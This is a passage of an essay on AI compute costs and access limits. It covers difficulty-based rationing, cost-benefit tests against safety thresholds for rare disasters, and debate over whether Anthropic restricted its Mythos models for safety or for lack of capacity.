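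Ord also points out that extra compute helps most with tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. A company can therefore spend a thousand times more on a hard problem than on an easy one. This could help poorer users if the company rationed by difficulty, giving every user long reasoning when a question needs it and a quick answer when it doesn't. Such a system would depend on the router classifying questions accurately, and people would soon learn to make easy questions look hard.

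Heavy use of compute also affects which companies can compete. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that serving ChatGPT's traffic would take at least 120,000 H100s, costing $3.6 billion, and argue that costs on this scale shut out universities and small companies. Ord expects higher running costs to help smaller companies in one respect, because a company with a thousand customers is at less of a disadvantage when most of the cost comes from serving each customer than when everyone must first pay for an enormous training run. Both effects can occur together, since a small company might be able to afford to serve a few demanding customers but not a billion ordinary ones.

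### Cost and safety in the same decision

The formula can handle ordinary harms, but its results for rare disasters are uncomfortable. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that does $300 billion in damage. The expected harm is $300 million a year. The survey by Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans' use of generative AI was worth about $97 billion a year, so a model with even a hundredth of that value would pass. OpenAI's safety framework, by contrast, does not allow the release of a model that exceeds its limit on severe risk, however useful the model is.

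A separate safety limit makes sense when there is a small chance of very large harm, because nobody can estimate the probability well and the people harmed may never have used the model. If the true chance of a $300 billion harm were one in a hundred, the expected harm would be $3 billion, and a model that had passed the cost test on a lower estimate would fail it.

High costs can provide some safety by accident. Ord calculates that if a company uses 100 times as much compute for each request, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. The first systems that match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would give policymakers and researchers time to study them before they spread. A high price also keeps out people with little money or little need. But Ord warns that someone who wants help with a few dangerous tasks, such as building a weapon, could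 afford to spend heavily on each one.

Safety and cost are harder to separate when a company gives only one of them as its reason. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that sceptics suspected Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it lacked the capacity to serve it, while Anthropic said its reason was purely safety. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* quotes the leaked draft announcement, in which Anthropic said it would have to make Mythos "much more efficient before any general release". Efficiency was therefore a condition of general release at some point, whatever Anthropic's other concerns.

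Thompson suggested in April that Anthropic had a further business reason to sell Mythos only to selected customers, because this would make the model harder to copy and help Anthropic keep its prices high. Competitors can use distillation to copy a leading model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic said three Chinese developers had done this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

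None of this shows that the safety reason was false. A company can believe a model is dangerous and also be short of chips, and a limited release would then solve both problems. Thompson thinks Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments. He finds this both effective and worrying, because its safety decisions so often suit its business.

AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback* argues that a company that limits access mainly because of cost would keep more trust by saying so. The article is unsigned and gives no test results for the critics' claim that freely available models could match Mythos, but older research supports its point about trust. Coppock (2003) summarises a study by the marketing researchers Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier on how people react when companies support good causes. People didn't much mind that a company benefited,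 but they thought worst of it when the benefit was obvious and the company claimed to act only for the public good.

That study concerned marketing campaigns, where a customer who stops believing a company's charity advertisements may buy another brand. The stakes are higher for safety claims, because a government that stops believing safety warnings may ignore one that is true. An unstated cost motive can therefore do damage even when the safety concern is real, because people who discover the motive may also doubt the next warning.

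A company that admits a chip shortage reveals a weakness to competitors, and customers may offer more money to get around a limit they now believe is only about cost. The company can reduce the second risk by stating a separate condition for each reason for the limit, such as "until the safeguards pass these tests" and "until we have enough capacity". The first condition would still apply if chip prices fell.

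In June 2026, Anthropic gave separate reasons for limiting access to two models. It restricted Mythos 5 to approved organisations on safety grounds, and it told subscribers that their access to Fable 5 depended on capacity. Many customers disliked the limits on Fable 5, but they did not have to guess whether a safety warning was really about computing capacity.
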